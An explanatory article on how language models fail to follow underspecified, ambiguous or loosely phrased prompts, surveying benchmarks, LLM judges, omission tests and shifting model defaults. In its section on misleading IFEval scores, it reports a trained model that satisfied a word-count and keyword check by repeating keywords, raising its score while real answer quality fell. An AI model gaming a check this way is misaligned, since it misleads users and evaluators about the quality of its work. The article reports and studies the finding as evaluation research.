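# Instruction-following failures in language models under underspecified or ambiguous prompts

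## What it means for a prompt to be underspecified or ambiguous

A large language model is a computer program that responds to a written request, called a prompt, by producing text and, increasingly, code, charts and actions in other software. Much of its usefulness depends on instruction following, which means producing output with the properties the user asked for. Users rarely list every property they want. They leave some out, word others so that two readings are possible, and describe others without using the usual name. The model has to settle these open points, and sometimes it does so in a way the user did not want.

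### How a model comes to follow instructions

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. A model with only this training continues text, so if given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

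Instruction tuning keeps the same objective and changes the text. Developers collect many instructions, each with a good answer that a person or another model wrote, and train the model to predict the answer from the instruction. Next comes preference tuning, in which raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, developers fit a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers also train many recent models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

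None of these stages supplies what a particular user had in mind but did not type. An instruction in the training data comes with one answer even where several would have done, and whoever wrote that answer had to settle what the instruction left open. Raters typically see the prompt but not the intention behind it, which affects their judgments. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found that people comparing answers to vague queries agreed with each other about 3 to 5 percentage points more often when they saw some context about the user. A trained model therefore presumably fills gaps in ways that reflect its writers and raters. A model's default for a property is what it does when the prompt does not mention that property.

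### Underspecified, ambiguous and loosely phrased prompts

A requirement is a checkable property that the user wants the output to have, whether or not the prompt states it. A prompt is underspecified when it omits a requirement the user cares about, so that different outputs can satisfy its wording. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in nearly the same way, as a prompt that lacks essential requirements and so allows valid but inconsistent behaviours. Its example is a developer's prompt for a travel adviser that specifies the task and a friendly tone and rules out bookings, but doesn't mention visas. When a traveller requests a seven-day trip to China in July, an itinerary with a reminder about entry rules and one without it both comply with the prompt, but the traveller who gets no reminder could be turned back at the border.

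An ambiguous prompt can be read in two or more ways, each with its own correct output. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define a query q as ambiguous when |A(q)| > 1, where A(q) is the set of valid solutions to q. In one of their examples, "seniority" could mean age, rank in the organisation or date of joining, and each meaning gives a different result. To specify the answer the user intends, they add a set of preferences P, chosen so that q and P together have exactly one solution and no preference in P is unnecessary.

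Taken literally, the formula also covers underspecified prompts, since an omitted requirement leaves more than one valid solution. The difference is that "seniority" has several meanings, one of which the user must have had in mind, whereas the travel prompt has a single meaning but leaves out requirements. Not all researchers draw the line there. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, a thesis on the linguistics of the problem, uses "underspecified" for any query whose words map to several possible meanings. This makes ambiguity one type of underspecification, along with vagueness ("The coffee in Rome is expensive") and sentences with a missing piece ("Paracetamol is better", but than what?). The possible meanings of a vague word lie on a continuous scale, while an ambiguous word has a few distinct ones.

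A loosely phrased prompt mentions the requirement, but uses a wrong or vague term for it. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a dataset of questions about tables, includes deliberate examples, such as a user asking "how is the environment?" when they need the "green coverage ratio" column. The question contains part of the information, and a listener who knows the table could infer which column the user means.

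A single request can have all of these problems. For example, if a manager types "Show me sales by region and over time", at least four things are unclear.

| Open point | Outputs that all satisfy the words |
|---|---|
| One chart or two | One chart with a line for each region; or one chart of regional totals and another of total sales over time |
| Period | The last quarter, the last twelve months, every year on record |
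| Chart type | Lines, bars, a map for the regions |
| Linked or not | Two independent charts; or two charts in which clicking a region changes the timeline |

The first row is an ambiguity, because "and" can join two ways of dividing up the same figures or two separate requests. The other rows are omissions. The phrasing may also be loose, if the manager wants a dashboard but typed "show me" for lack of the word. Three layouts (one chart, two separate charts, two linked charts), three periods and two chart types already make eighteen possible outputs. Real chart requests are often simpler. Dutta and colleagues counted 2,251 readings for 747 ambiguous requests from a benchmark, about three each.

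Many of these open points are harmless. In Dutta and colleagues' scheme, P contains only what the user cares about, and any reasonable choice will do for everything else. If a manager wants two linked charts covering the last twelve months and does not mind whether they use lines or bars, P has two members. A colleague who types the same sentence may care only about the period. How underspecified a prompt is therefore depends on who wrote it and cannot be judged from the text alone.

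The effect also depends on what kind of information is missing or ambiguous. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on missing and ambiguous information about the goal, the context and the constraints. An unclear goal lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context mainly made agents use more tokens, about 66,600 more per task, with no gain in success. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with those constraints by 73 points. This last failure is probably the hardest for a user to notice, because the task looks finished.

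### How often people leave things out

Estimates of how many prompts are underspecified or ambiguous vary widely, mostly because researchers use different criteria. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five benchmarks. About 2,500 of them came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put their own questions to two models and vote on the answers. GPT-4o labelled 18.27% of the queries as incomplete, meaning they lacked information essential to any answer, and only 1.87% as ambiguous. It labelled 76.17% as open-ended, though users may have intended those questions to be open-ended. When three models judged whether each query needed more context, all three agreed that 1,881 queries, or 53%, did.

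Human annotators with a search engine found far more ambiguity. Huang describes AmbigNQ, a set of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, and about half the questions had more than one. The gap between 2% and 50% is weak evidence of any difference between the two groups of users, because someone who searches an encyclopedia for alternative readings will find some that neither the user nor a casual judge would think of.

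Studies that follow people through a task show more directly what they leave out of their prompts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in Britain to act out medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned further symptoms later. With so few transcripts, the share of incomplete first messages can only be estimated at roughly 36% to 70%. The chatbots tested are now old, but the first message depends on the person rather than the model.

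In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) logged three junior researchers for two weeks as they used a research agent, a model that searches the literature and writes a cited report. When a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, they compared the first version with the last. Of 203 such pairs, 176 had new information in the final version. Among those 176, 45% of the first versions lacked scope, such as a time period or a population, 37% lacked the precise technical term, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with some overlap. Because the sample contains only queries that someone reworded, it can't show how often queries in general lack such information, but the breakdown suggests that loose phrasing is nearly as common a reason for rewording as missing scope.

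Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures from a much larger pool. *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that users clarify their goal in about half of conversations and give examples of good output in around 41%. In Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, users who are making something, such as a document or a piece of code, are 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify the goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. However, a conversation can be complete without a clarified goal, as when a user writes "Translate this sentence into French."

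*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) misreports a figure from an earlier experiment when it states in an appendix that users revealed their whole instruction 34% of the time, and so left something out in most cases. The figure comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which paid participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with a chatbot's help. It is the share of conversations in which the participant's first real prompt repeated the question almost exactly, the model replied with an answer, and the participant submitted that answer. It therefore excludes anyone who typed out the full question but rejected the model's answer. The share of participants who gave the whole question must be at least 34% and could be a good deal higher, but Chang and colleagues don't report it. They also disabled copy and paste, which would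 tend to shorten what people typed. Most users may have left something out, but this experiment does not establish that.

The same data do link incomplete prompts to wrong answers. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which a participant using GPT-4o answered a question wrong, even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 trials. In 69% of these conversations, the first prompt was not a close copy of the question. Often it was a related question that left out a critical piece. Without the same figure for conversations that ended in a correct answer, it is unclear how much of the error this explains.

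### Whose failure it is

If the manager wanted two linked charts but didn't ask for them, a model that produced one did not clearly do anything wrong. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) make a similar argument about benchmarks in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*. They used a model to classify 3,824 questions from four standard test sets and found that between 15.9% and 53.4% of each set was underspecified. The question in their title is one example. The recorded answer is Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. But "the Championship" is also the name of English football's second division, where Leicester has played, so the model may have answered a different question. When they had a model rewrite underspecified questions to add the missing details, GPT-4o's score on one test set rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. They conclude that many apparent failures are caused by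 how the question is written.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this gain is an upper bound. The rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so it could have added hints along with the clarifications. They checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, which rules out plain copying but not subtler hints. Their classifier also matched existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time.

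Linguists start from the way people talk, and their view is less favourable to the model. Huang argues in the thesis that leaving things out is normal and efficient, because speaker and listener share a context and spelling it out would waste effort on both sides. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in lectures in 1967. He held that people in conversation assume they are cooperating, and that a cooperative speaker says as much as the purpose requires and no more. In one of his examples, a man beside a stationary car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The man can assume without being told that the garage is open and sells petrol, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. People bring the same expectation to a prompt. Yang and colleagues observe that even professional developers write prompts assuming the model will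 fill the gaps with common sense, as a person would, and in their experiments models often did meet unstated requirements.

Grice's account also puts a duty on the speaker. How much a speaker needs to say depends on what the listener already knows, and a model has little context beyond perhaps the date, a rough location and some earlier chats. Huang's thesis gives the example "When did we become a unified country?", which Meta's Llama 3.3 answered for the United States. A stranger would have had to ask which country was meant, though a friend of the person asking would have known.

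Users cannot always supply what is missing from a prompt. Patients do not know which symptoms matter, and a sensible doctor does not blame them for an incomplete first description. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that people turn to research agents with questions they cannot answer themselves, and may lack the technical terms to ask them precisely.

Dutta and colleagues count an incorrect assumption whenever their simulated user has to correct a choice that the model made without asking, regardless of whether the model could have known better. This is a sound measure of the user's trouble, but a better test of whether the model failed is what a competent person would have done with the same words and context. If the manager's chart shows the months out of order, the model has failed, even though nobody asked for chronological order. If it shows the calendar year and the manager wanted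 the financial year, the model hasn't disobeyed any instruction, although it could have labelled the period clearly or asked a clarifying question. If the manager had asked for "a couple of graphs that move together" and received two unlinked charts, the complaint would be fair, because most analysts would have understood the request.

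## How instruction following is measured

Researchers who compare how well models follow instructions have thousands of outputs to check, so they automate the checking. When a requirement is exact, they write a short program that counts words, searches for a required term or tests whether the output is valid JSON. For other requirements they use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the output and a list of criteria, called a rubric, and decides whether the output meets each one.

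A program always returns the same result for the same text and costs almost nothing to run, but it checks only the property its author had in mind. A judge can assess tone or content but makes mistakes. Some benchmarks therefore use both. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to check length, format and keywords, and a judge to assess style and tone. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a single score, so a document with perfect formatting and no real content scores close to zero.

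### IFEval and its two accuracies

Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google built IFEval, the best-known test scored by a program, and described it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable instruction, such as "answer with at least 400 words" or "use no commas". Each prompt began as an ordinary task with one to three of these instructions at the end. A language model then reworded the prompts and people edited them, because a model tested on one fixed phrasing might have learned only that phrasing.

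IFEval reports two main figures. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that it followed. Suppose three prompts contain one, two and three instructions, and a model fails only a word-count instruction in the third prompt. Its instruction-level accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, and its prompt-level accuracy is 2/3, or 67%.

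In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89% on IFEval by prompt, which requires following every instruction in the prompt, and 83.57% by instruction. *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026), which uses IFEval as a side check, lists 834 instructions in the benchmark. GPT-4 therefore missed 137 instructions across 125 prompts, and at least 113 of those prompts failed on a single instruction. Prompt-level accuracy is closer to what a user experiences, since a report that breaks one rule out of three usually still needs fixing.

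Both figures come from strict scoring, which checks the output unchanged. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this rejects some good answers. For example, if an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the added asterisks prevent a match. They therefore added a loose score, which also accepts an output if it passes after the program removes such marks, the first line or the last line. Under loose scoring, GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy rose to 79.30%. Loose scoring can accept bad answers, however, because removing a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

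### Why high scores on IFEval mislead

IFEval no longer separates good models from each other. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 64 models in June 2026, with Qwen3.5-27B in first place at 95.0%. Scores have risen partly because developers have had the list of 25 instruction types since 2023, and some generate training data directly from it, as the technical report on the model Nemotron-4 340B describes.

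Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested how well models' instruction following carries over to new constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 prompts from real chatbot users. One constraint requires twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Tülu-3-8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026) reports similar gaps for larger models. GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.4% and 39.7%.

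These gaps overstate the effect of familiarity, because many of the new constraints are also harder. Another experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues better separates familiarity from difficulty. They trained models on IFEval's own constraint types but changed the numbers, so a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits below 20. All the models took the same test, and those trained on different numbers consistently scored lower than those trained on the test's own range.

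Scores on IFBench have since risen considerably. In late November 2026, the highest result on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Models have become better at these constraints, but the constraints have also been public since July 2025, together with 29 others that Pyatkin and colleagues released for training, so IFBench is probably more familiar to models than it was. On the newer LIFT-Bench, frontier models again fall well short of a perfect score when constraints apply to a whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 out of 1 in that condition, compared with 0.96 when each constraint applied to a named section. The best model on whole-document constraints, Kimi K3, reached 0.84.

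A program-checked score can also rise while the answers get worse. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a maths problem to a model they had trained to satisfy program-checked constraints. The prompt also required certain keywords and at least 972 words, and the model printed the keywords over and over. The same kind of training raised one model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3.

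### How far to trust an LLM judge

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of outputs. Liu and colleagues found that their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched human evaluation 94.6% to 97.3% of the time, depending on the language. But simple agreement can overstate a judge's ability when most requirements are met. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,011 responses from 16 models, and the responses met 74.6% of the requirements. A judge that marked every requirement as met would agree with the human labels about three quarters of the time.

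Wen, Niu and colleagues scored judges separately on compliance and violations. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that, for violations, combines the share a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The best model judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.909 on compliance but only 0.681 on violations. People scored 0.744 on violations, so humans also find them hard to identify. Violations matter most in a study of failures, and a judge that misses many of them will make a model seem to follow instructions better than it does.

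Later judges do better on some material. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups of people label 2,458 cases, settled the disagreements and scored judges against the resulting labels. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

| Material | Best judge | Balanced accuracy | Human annotators |
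|---|---|---|---|
| Long research reports | Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Records of coding agents at work | GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

Most of the remaining errors came from judges that either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added conditions that the criterion did not contain, such as a particular wording. Adding conditions is especially awkward when the prompt is vague, because the judge penalises an output for breaking a rule that neither the user nor the researcher set.

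The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of model. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score the same responses, and the share of requirements met was 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges took one criterion at a time and wrote out their reasoning first, the range narrowed to 62–74%. Peng and colleagues also found that handling four or five criteria at once lowered every judge's accuracy on the coding records, often by more than ten points. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge helped, but further votes added little because they repeat the judge's consistent errors.

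It is less clear how much a panel of different judges would help. Peng and colleagues found that only 16% to 21% of errors overlapped among three leading judges, which favours a panel. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges repeated 80 or 81 of 84 errors that one judging model had made with high confidence. Both results could hold if judges make different mistakes on hard cases but the same mistakes where a criterion's wording clearly points to an answer that people reject. A panel would then mainly remove the mistakes that judges don't share.

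Judges have other known biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises findings that the order of two answers can affect judges' decisions and that judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. It also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters, so even consistent judges need to be checked against people.

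### Three designs for loose prompts

The prompts in the benchmarks above state every requirement. When prompts omit requirements or state them loosely, researchers need something else to compare the output with, and they have three main ways of getting it.

An omission test compares a model's outputs when a requirement is stated with its outputs when the requirement is left out. The model, the task, the rest of the prompt and the check stay fixed, and the researcher counts how often the output meets the requirement in each version. The rate without the statement measures the model's default behavior, and the rate with it measures how well the model can comply when told. Using this approach, Yang and colleagues found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements. The test cannot show that users want the requirement, and a researcher who chooses to leave out obscure requirements will find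 low default rates.

A paraphrase test rewords a request without changing its meaning. The researcher either counts compliance under each wording or, as in the score reliable@k, gives credit only if the model complies with all k versions. A drop in compliance shows that wording matters, but not which word caused the drop, because paraphrases usually differ in several words and in length. The test also requires paraphrases that mean the same thing, which "linked charts" and "charts side by side" do not.

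*MulDimIF* comes close to a paraphrase test. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed constraints separately, wove them into the request or illustrated them with three worked examples. Across 18 models, most of them now old, accuracy averaged 63% with examples, 57% with a list and 52% with the constraints woven in, though two Gemini models did slightly better with woven-in constraints than with a list. Each request appeared in only one of the three forms, so part of the difference could come from the requests themselves.

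The third design uses a simulated user, a second model that plays the person making the request. Researchers give it a full list of requirements, while the model under test sees only the vague opening message and learns more if it asks. The list and the simulated user's instructions stay fixed. Researchers can then count how many requirements the final output meets, how many clarifying questions the model asked and, as Dutta and colleagues did, how many wrong assumptions it made without asking. This design cannot show how real people would respond. A simulated user has a full list of requirements and answers every question, whereas a real manager may not think about the period a chart should cover until they see the chart. Signs of dissatisfaction in real conversations can provide a partial check.

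### An omission test on the sales request

Suppose a company wants to know what its model does when a manager types "Show me sales by region and over time". A tester writes four prompts and attaches the same three-year sales file to each. The first prompt is the manager's request alone. The others each add one sentence: "Put the months in calendar order", "Cover only the last twelve months" or "Link two charts so that clicking a region changes the timeline". The tester runs each prompt 50 times, each time in a new conversation. One script reads the dates from the charts, and another clicks on a region to check whether the timeline changes.

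These counts are invented, to show how to read the result:

| Requirement | Met when stated | Met when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Months in calendar order | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Last twelve months only | 47 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Two linked charts | 38 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Managers need not mention calendar order, because the model uses it by default. Errors in the period come from underspecification, since the model usually restricts the chart to twelve months when told to but seldom does so otherwise. The linked charts have a second problem, which is that the model fails 12 times in 50 even with a clear instruction. Better prompts would therefore help a great deal but would not prevent every failure.

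A result of 11 in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The tester should also try a prompt with an irrelevant extra sentence, such as "The file comes from the finance team", to check whether any added text changes the output. The company still has to ask its managers whether they want twelve months.

### Where such tests go wrong

This test would have been nearly useless with only one run per prompt, because a model that chooses the last twelve months in 22% of runs will fail a single trial 78% of the time, and the tester could not then distinguish it from a model that never chooses them. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes IFEval's default settings, which also produce one answer per prompt, with the temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing each token) at zero. One answer per prompt is tolerable for an average over 541 prompts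 but reveals little about any one of them. Goldstein and colleagues ran each of their examples eight times.

*When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, 2025) tested 256 models in October 2025 on only twenty prompts, running each prompt once per model. Models passed 43.7% of the 5,120 trials. Each model's score depends on just twenty results, so a score of 75% is compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 53% to 89%. The ten-second time limit may also have penalised models that reason at length before answering.

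Their conclusions about types of instruction are weaker still. Young and colleagues contrast simple letter manipulation, which most models failed, with the supposedly harder task of finding a prime above 10,000, which 66.4% passed. But the printed prompt for the prime task only tells the model to output exactly "10007". Half of the twenty prompts are copying exercises like this. It is hard to believe that a third of the models could not copy five digits, so the time limit, the scoring or confusion over whether to include the quotation marks probably contributed to the failures. The paper also gives two pass rates, 5.5% and 14.8%, for the same JSON task.

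Running prompts one after another in the same chat can also distort results. If the bare sales request comes after the version that mentions linked charts, the model may carry the linking over, and the test no longer measures how it handles the omission. Earlier turns can change scores substantially. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models scored 45.9% on IFBench when the constraint came with the task, and 71.7% when it came later, in a request to rewrite an existing answer.

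Scoring can also miss a correct answer that takes an unexpected form, and vague requests allow more such forms than precise ones. A script that checks for two separate chart files will reject one file with two linked panels. Laban and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat models responded to underspecified queries with hedging, refusals and clarifying questions as well as direct answers. Counting a sensible question about the period as a missing chart rewards guessing. The tester should decide in advance how to score each type of response, and read a sample of the failures.

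Labels such as "strict" and "loose" mean different things in different benchmarks. In IFEval, loose scoring doesn't penalize stray formatting. In MaXIFE, it gives partial credit, so four answers scored 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 get a loose score of 50% and a strict score of 25%.

A high score on IFEval, IFBench or LIFT-Bench is no evidence that a model handles vague requests well, because the prompts state the requirements that the scorer checks. In the invented results above, a fully specified benchmark would record the 94% compliance with the twelve-month period but miss the 22%. The published accuracy figures for judges similarly apply only to clear criteria. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, and Wen, Niu and colleagues discarded instructions with ambiguous constraints. To know how well a judge performs on a request such as "a couple of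 graphs that move together", a researcher would need new human labels.

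## How models fill in requirements the prompt leaves out

The most detailed evidence on models' defaults comes from Yang and colleagues' omission test, published in final form at the ACL conference in July 2026. They measured how often models meet unstated requirements, how changing the model or prompt affects this, and whether stating every requirement solves the problem.

### Sixty requirements, stated and left out

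Yang and colleagues chose three tasks that companies might build a product on: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 requirements for each task. Some came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed others by brainstorming likely failures or by reviewing what three smaller models had got wrong. Yang and colleagues kept a GPT-4o proposal if at least one of three people with relevant background considered it important. The requirements included "highlight any visa or entry requirements" for travel advice and "use analogies and examples" for code.

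To compare stated with unstated requirements fairly, the study rotated which of a task's 20 requirements each prompt included. The first prompt stated requirements 1 to 10, the second stated 2 to 11, and so on to the twentieth, which stated 20 and 1 to 9. Every prompt therefore stated ten requirements, and every requirement appeared in ten prompts and was left out of the other ten. Each task had 20 prompts, and each prompt was run on 100 test inputs, so every model produced 6,000 outputs across the three tasks.

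A short program or an LLM judge then checked each output against all 20 requirements, including those left out of the prompt. One person reviewed 1,095 of the judge's verdicts, balanced between passes and failures where possible, and agreed with 95.6% of them.

### What the models guessed

The first comparison tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case.

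In 41.1% of cases where the prompt omitted a requirement, at least 98% of the outputs met it anyway, and Yang and colleagues describe the model as having guessed it. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, outputs met an unstated requirement 59.5% of the time, but models reached the 98% mark in only 25.1% of cases. The remaining cases can mislead developers, because a property that appears in six out of ten outputs can easily look dependable after a quick check.

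What the models guessed depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Number of the 60 | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every output | 36 | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 24 | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| Brainstormed | 14 | 40.0% |
| Found in smaller models' errors | 25 | 21.5% |

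A conditional requirement applies only to some inputs. For example, a visa reminder applies only to trips abroad. Without being told, models often opened with a summary and avoided special characters, but they seldom warned about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that model developers build in common formatting habits during training, whereas corner cases are hard to predict. The true rate for conditional requirements is probably even lower than the measured 22.9%, because the judge was told to count a requirement as met whenever it did not apply.

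Two of the other contrasts are less reliable. The format figure comes from only five requirements, and the requirements found in smaller models' errors were bound to have a low rate because GPT-4o proposed them after seeing models fail.

Models met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' own prompts by default, so developers wrote many instructions for things the model would have done anyway. Only 3 of the 21 requirements were conditional, although models most need explicit instructions for those.

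### Why a default is hard to rely on

Editing one line of a prompt can change a behaviour that the line doesn't mention. A developer might reasonably test the model, find that it mentions safety for solo travellers, and leave that requirement out of the prompt, but other parts of the prompt affect this default. The share of outputs meeting an unstated requirement varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Part of the variation among stated requirements came from conflicts, such as asking for easily skimmed text while forbidding the formatting that makes text skimmable. Once Yang and colleagues removed every requirement involved in a conflict, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and between 7 and 8 for unstated ones. The solo-travel requirement was among the most variable, although it conflicted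 with nothing else in the task.

Updating the model can also change how well it meets unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o, released in May, August and November 2024, and three of Llama 3. Most results held steady or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Scores fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The figures for the two further tasks were 4.3% and 2.3%.

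Developers could easily have taken the May-to-August update of GPT-4o for a minor revision. Yet the August version was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A shop that had tested its product descriptions in May would have had no reason to ask for skimmable text. In August, the same prompt would have produced denser descriptions without any error message. If the shop had stated the requirement, the new version's better instruction following might even have helped.

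Finding such a gap by reading outputs takes more work than developers usually put in. To notice an unstated requirement, a developer must come across an input to which it applies, the model must violate it, and the developer must recognise the violation. If these have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the number of outputs the developer must read to find the problem with probability p is

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − p₁p₂p₃).

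Suppose weather warnings matter for 20% of travel questions, the model omits them from half of those answers, and the developer notices every omission. Each output then has a 10% chance of revealing the gap, so the developer must read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. The developer would have to repeat this after every change of model or prompt, and for every requirement that might be missing.

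### Do newer models behave differently?

The models in the main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues report that their findings also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from later in 2025. The closest test of later models has a different design. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated phone, each with unstated requirements that the model could discover by exploring the phone. In one task, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The model also has to switch the sound to mono and centre the balance, or the two listeners will hear different things.

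A model passed a task only if it met every criterion. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of tasks, though it met 72.7% of criteria on average. Pass rates were low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The scores therefore don't measure how often models miss unstated requirements in everyday use. The models also could not ask the user questions.

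GPT-4.1 passed 18.5% of tasks, GPT-5 passed 44.9%, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is far too large to be chance. Task selection may explain part of it, since GPT-5 was one of the models used to choose the tasks and GPT-5.1 apparently wasn't. The results also can't rule out that GPT-5.1 is worse at phone tasks in general, because no version of the tasks stated the hidden requirements. They don't show that each new model fills gaps better than the last. Extra reasoning time barely helped, adding about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the other models.

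When models met some criteria and missed others, it was usually because they had not gathered the information they needed. They acted on the phone's initial state without checking the calendar or the existing accessibility settings, or turned on a feature without the settings it depended on. Good defaults are therefore not enough for an agent, which often has to look up facts to fill in a missing requirement.

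Model developers now publish some of the changes in default behaviour. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts literally and answering more concisely by default, and advises that customer-facing products may need explicit instructions about warmth and formatting. It also warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask a question where a user may expect it to make an assumption and continue. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists response length, literal instruction following and design defaults among the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, however, reports that Opus 5 performs well on prompts written for Opus 4.8. None of these documents gives rates, so developers still have to measure the effect on their own products. They do show that defaults kept changing in 2026, and a model that reads prompts more literally may well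 fill in fewer missing requirements.

Small tests by outsiders have also found changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) ran a handful of coding prompts on Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Some models also broke stated requirements by adding explanations when prompts asked for code only. With Sonnet 4, one database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that the service changed without notice, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness in the output would explain the failure just as well.

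Leading models may also be converging on the same defaults. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose answers depend on what "not" means, without specifying the meaning. Across 120 prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers in every category of puzzle, while open models varied widely. The two standard interpretations of "not" that came closest each matched at most 90 of those answers. A user who expected the models to follow either interpretation would therefore have predicted the wrong answer on at least a quarter of the prompts, and comparing the two models' answers would not have revealed the mismatch.

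### Why stating everything is no cure

Models meet stated requirements less often when a prompt contains many of them, which limits the obvious fix of stating every requirement. Yang and colleagues tested this by varying the number of stated requirements from 1 to 19. Models met a requirement stated on its own 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. In the health and lesson tasks, it fell from 95.0% to 78.5%.

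Scores fell by over five points on more than a third of the requirements, and by much more on a few. GPT-4o's score for using analogies when explaining code fell by 81.3 points, and Llama's score for mentioning transport options fell by 63.9. These are failures to follow a stated instruction, which is a different kind of error from a bad default.

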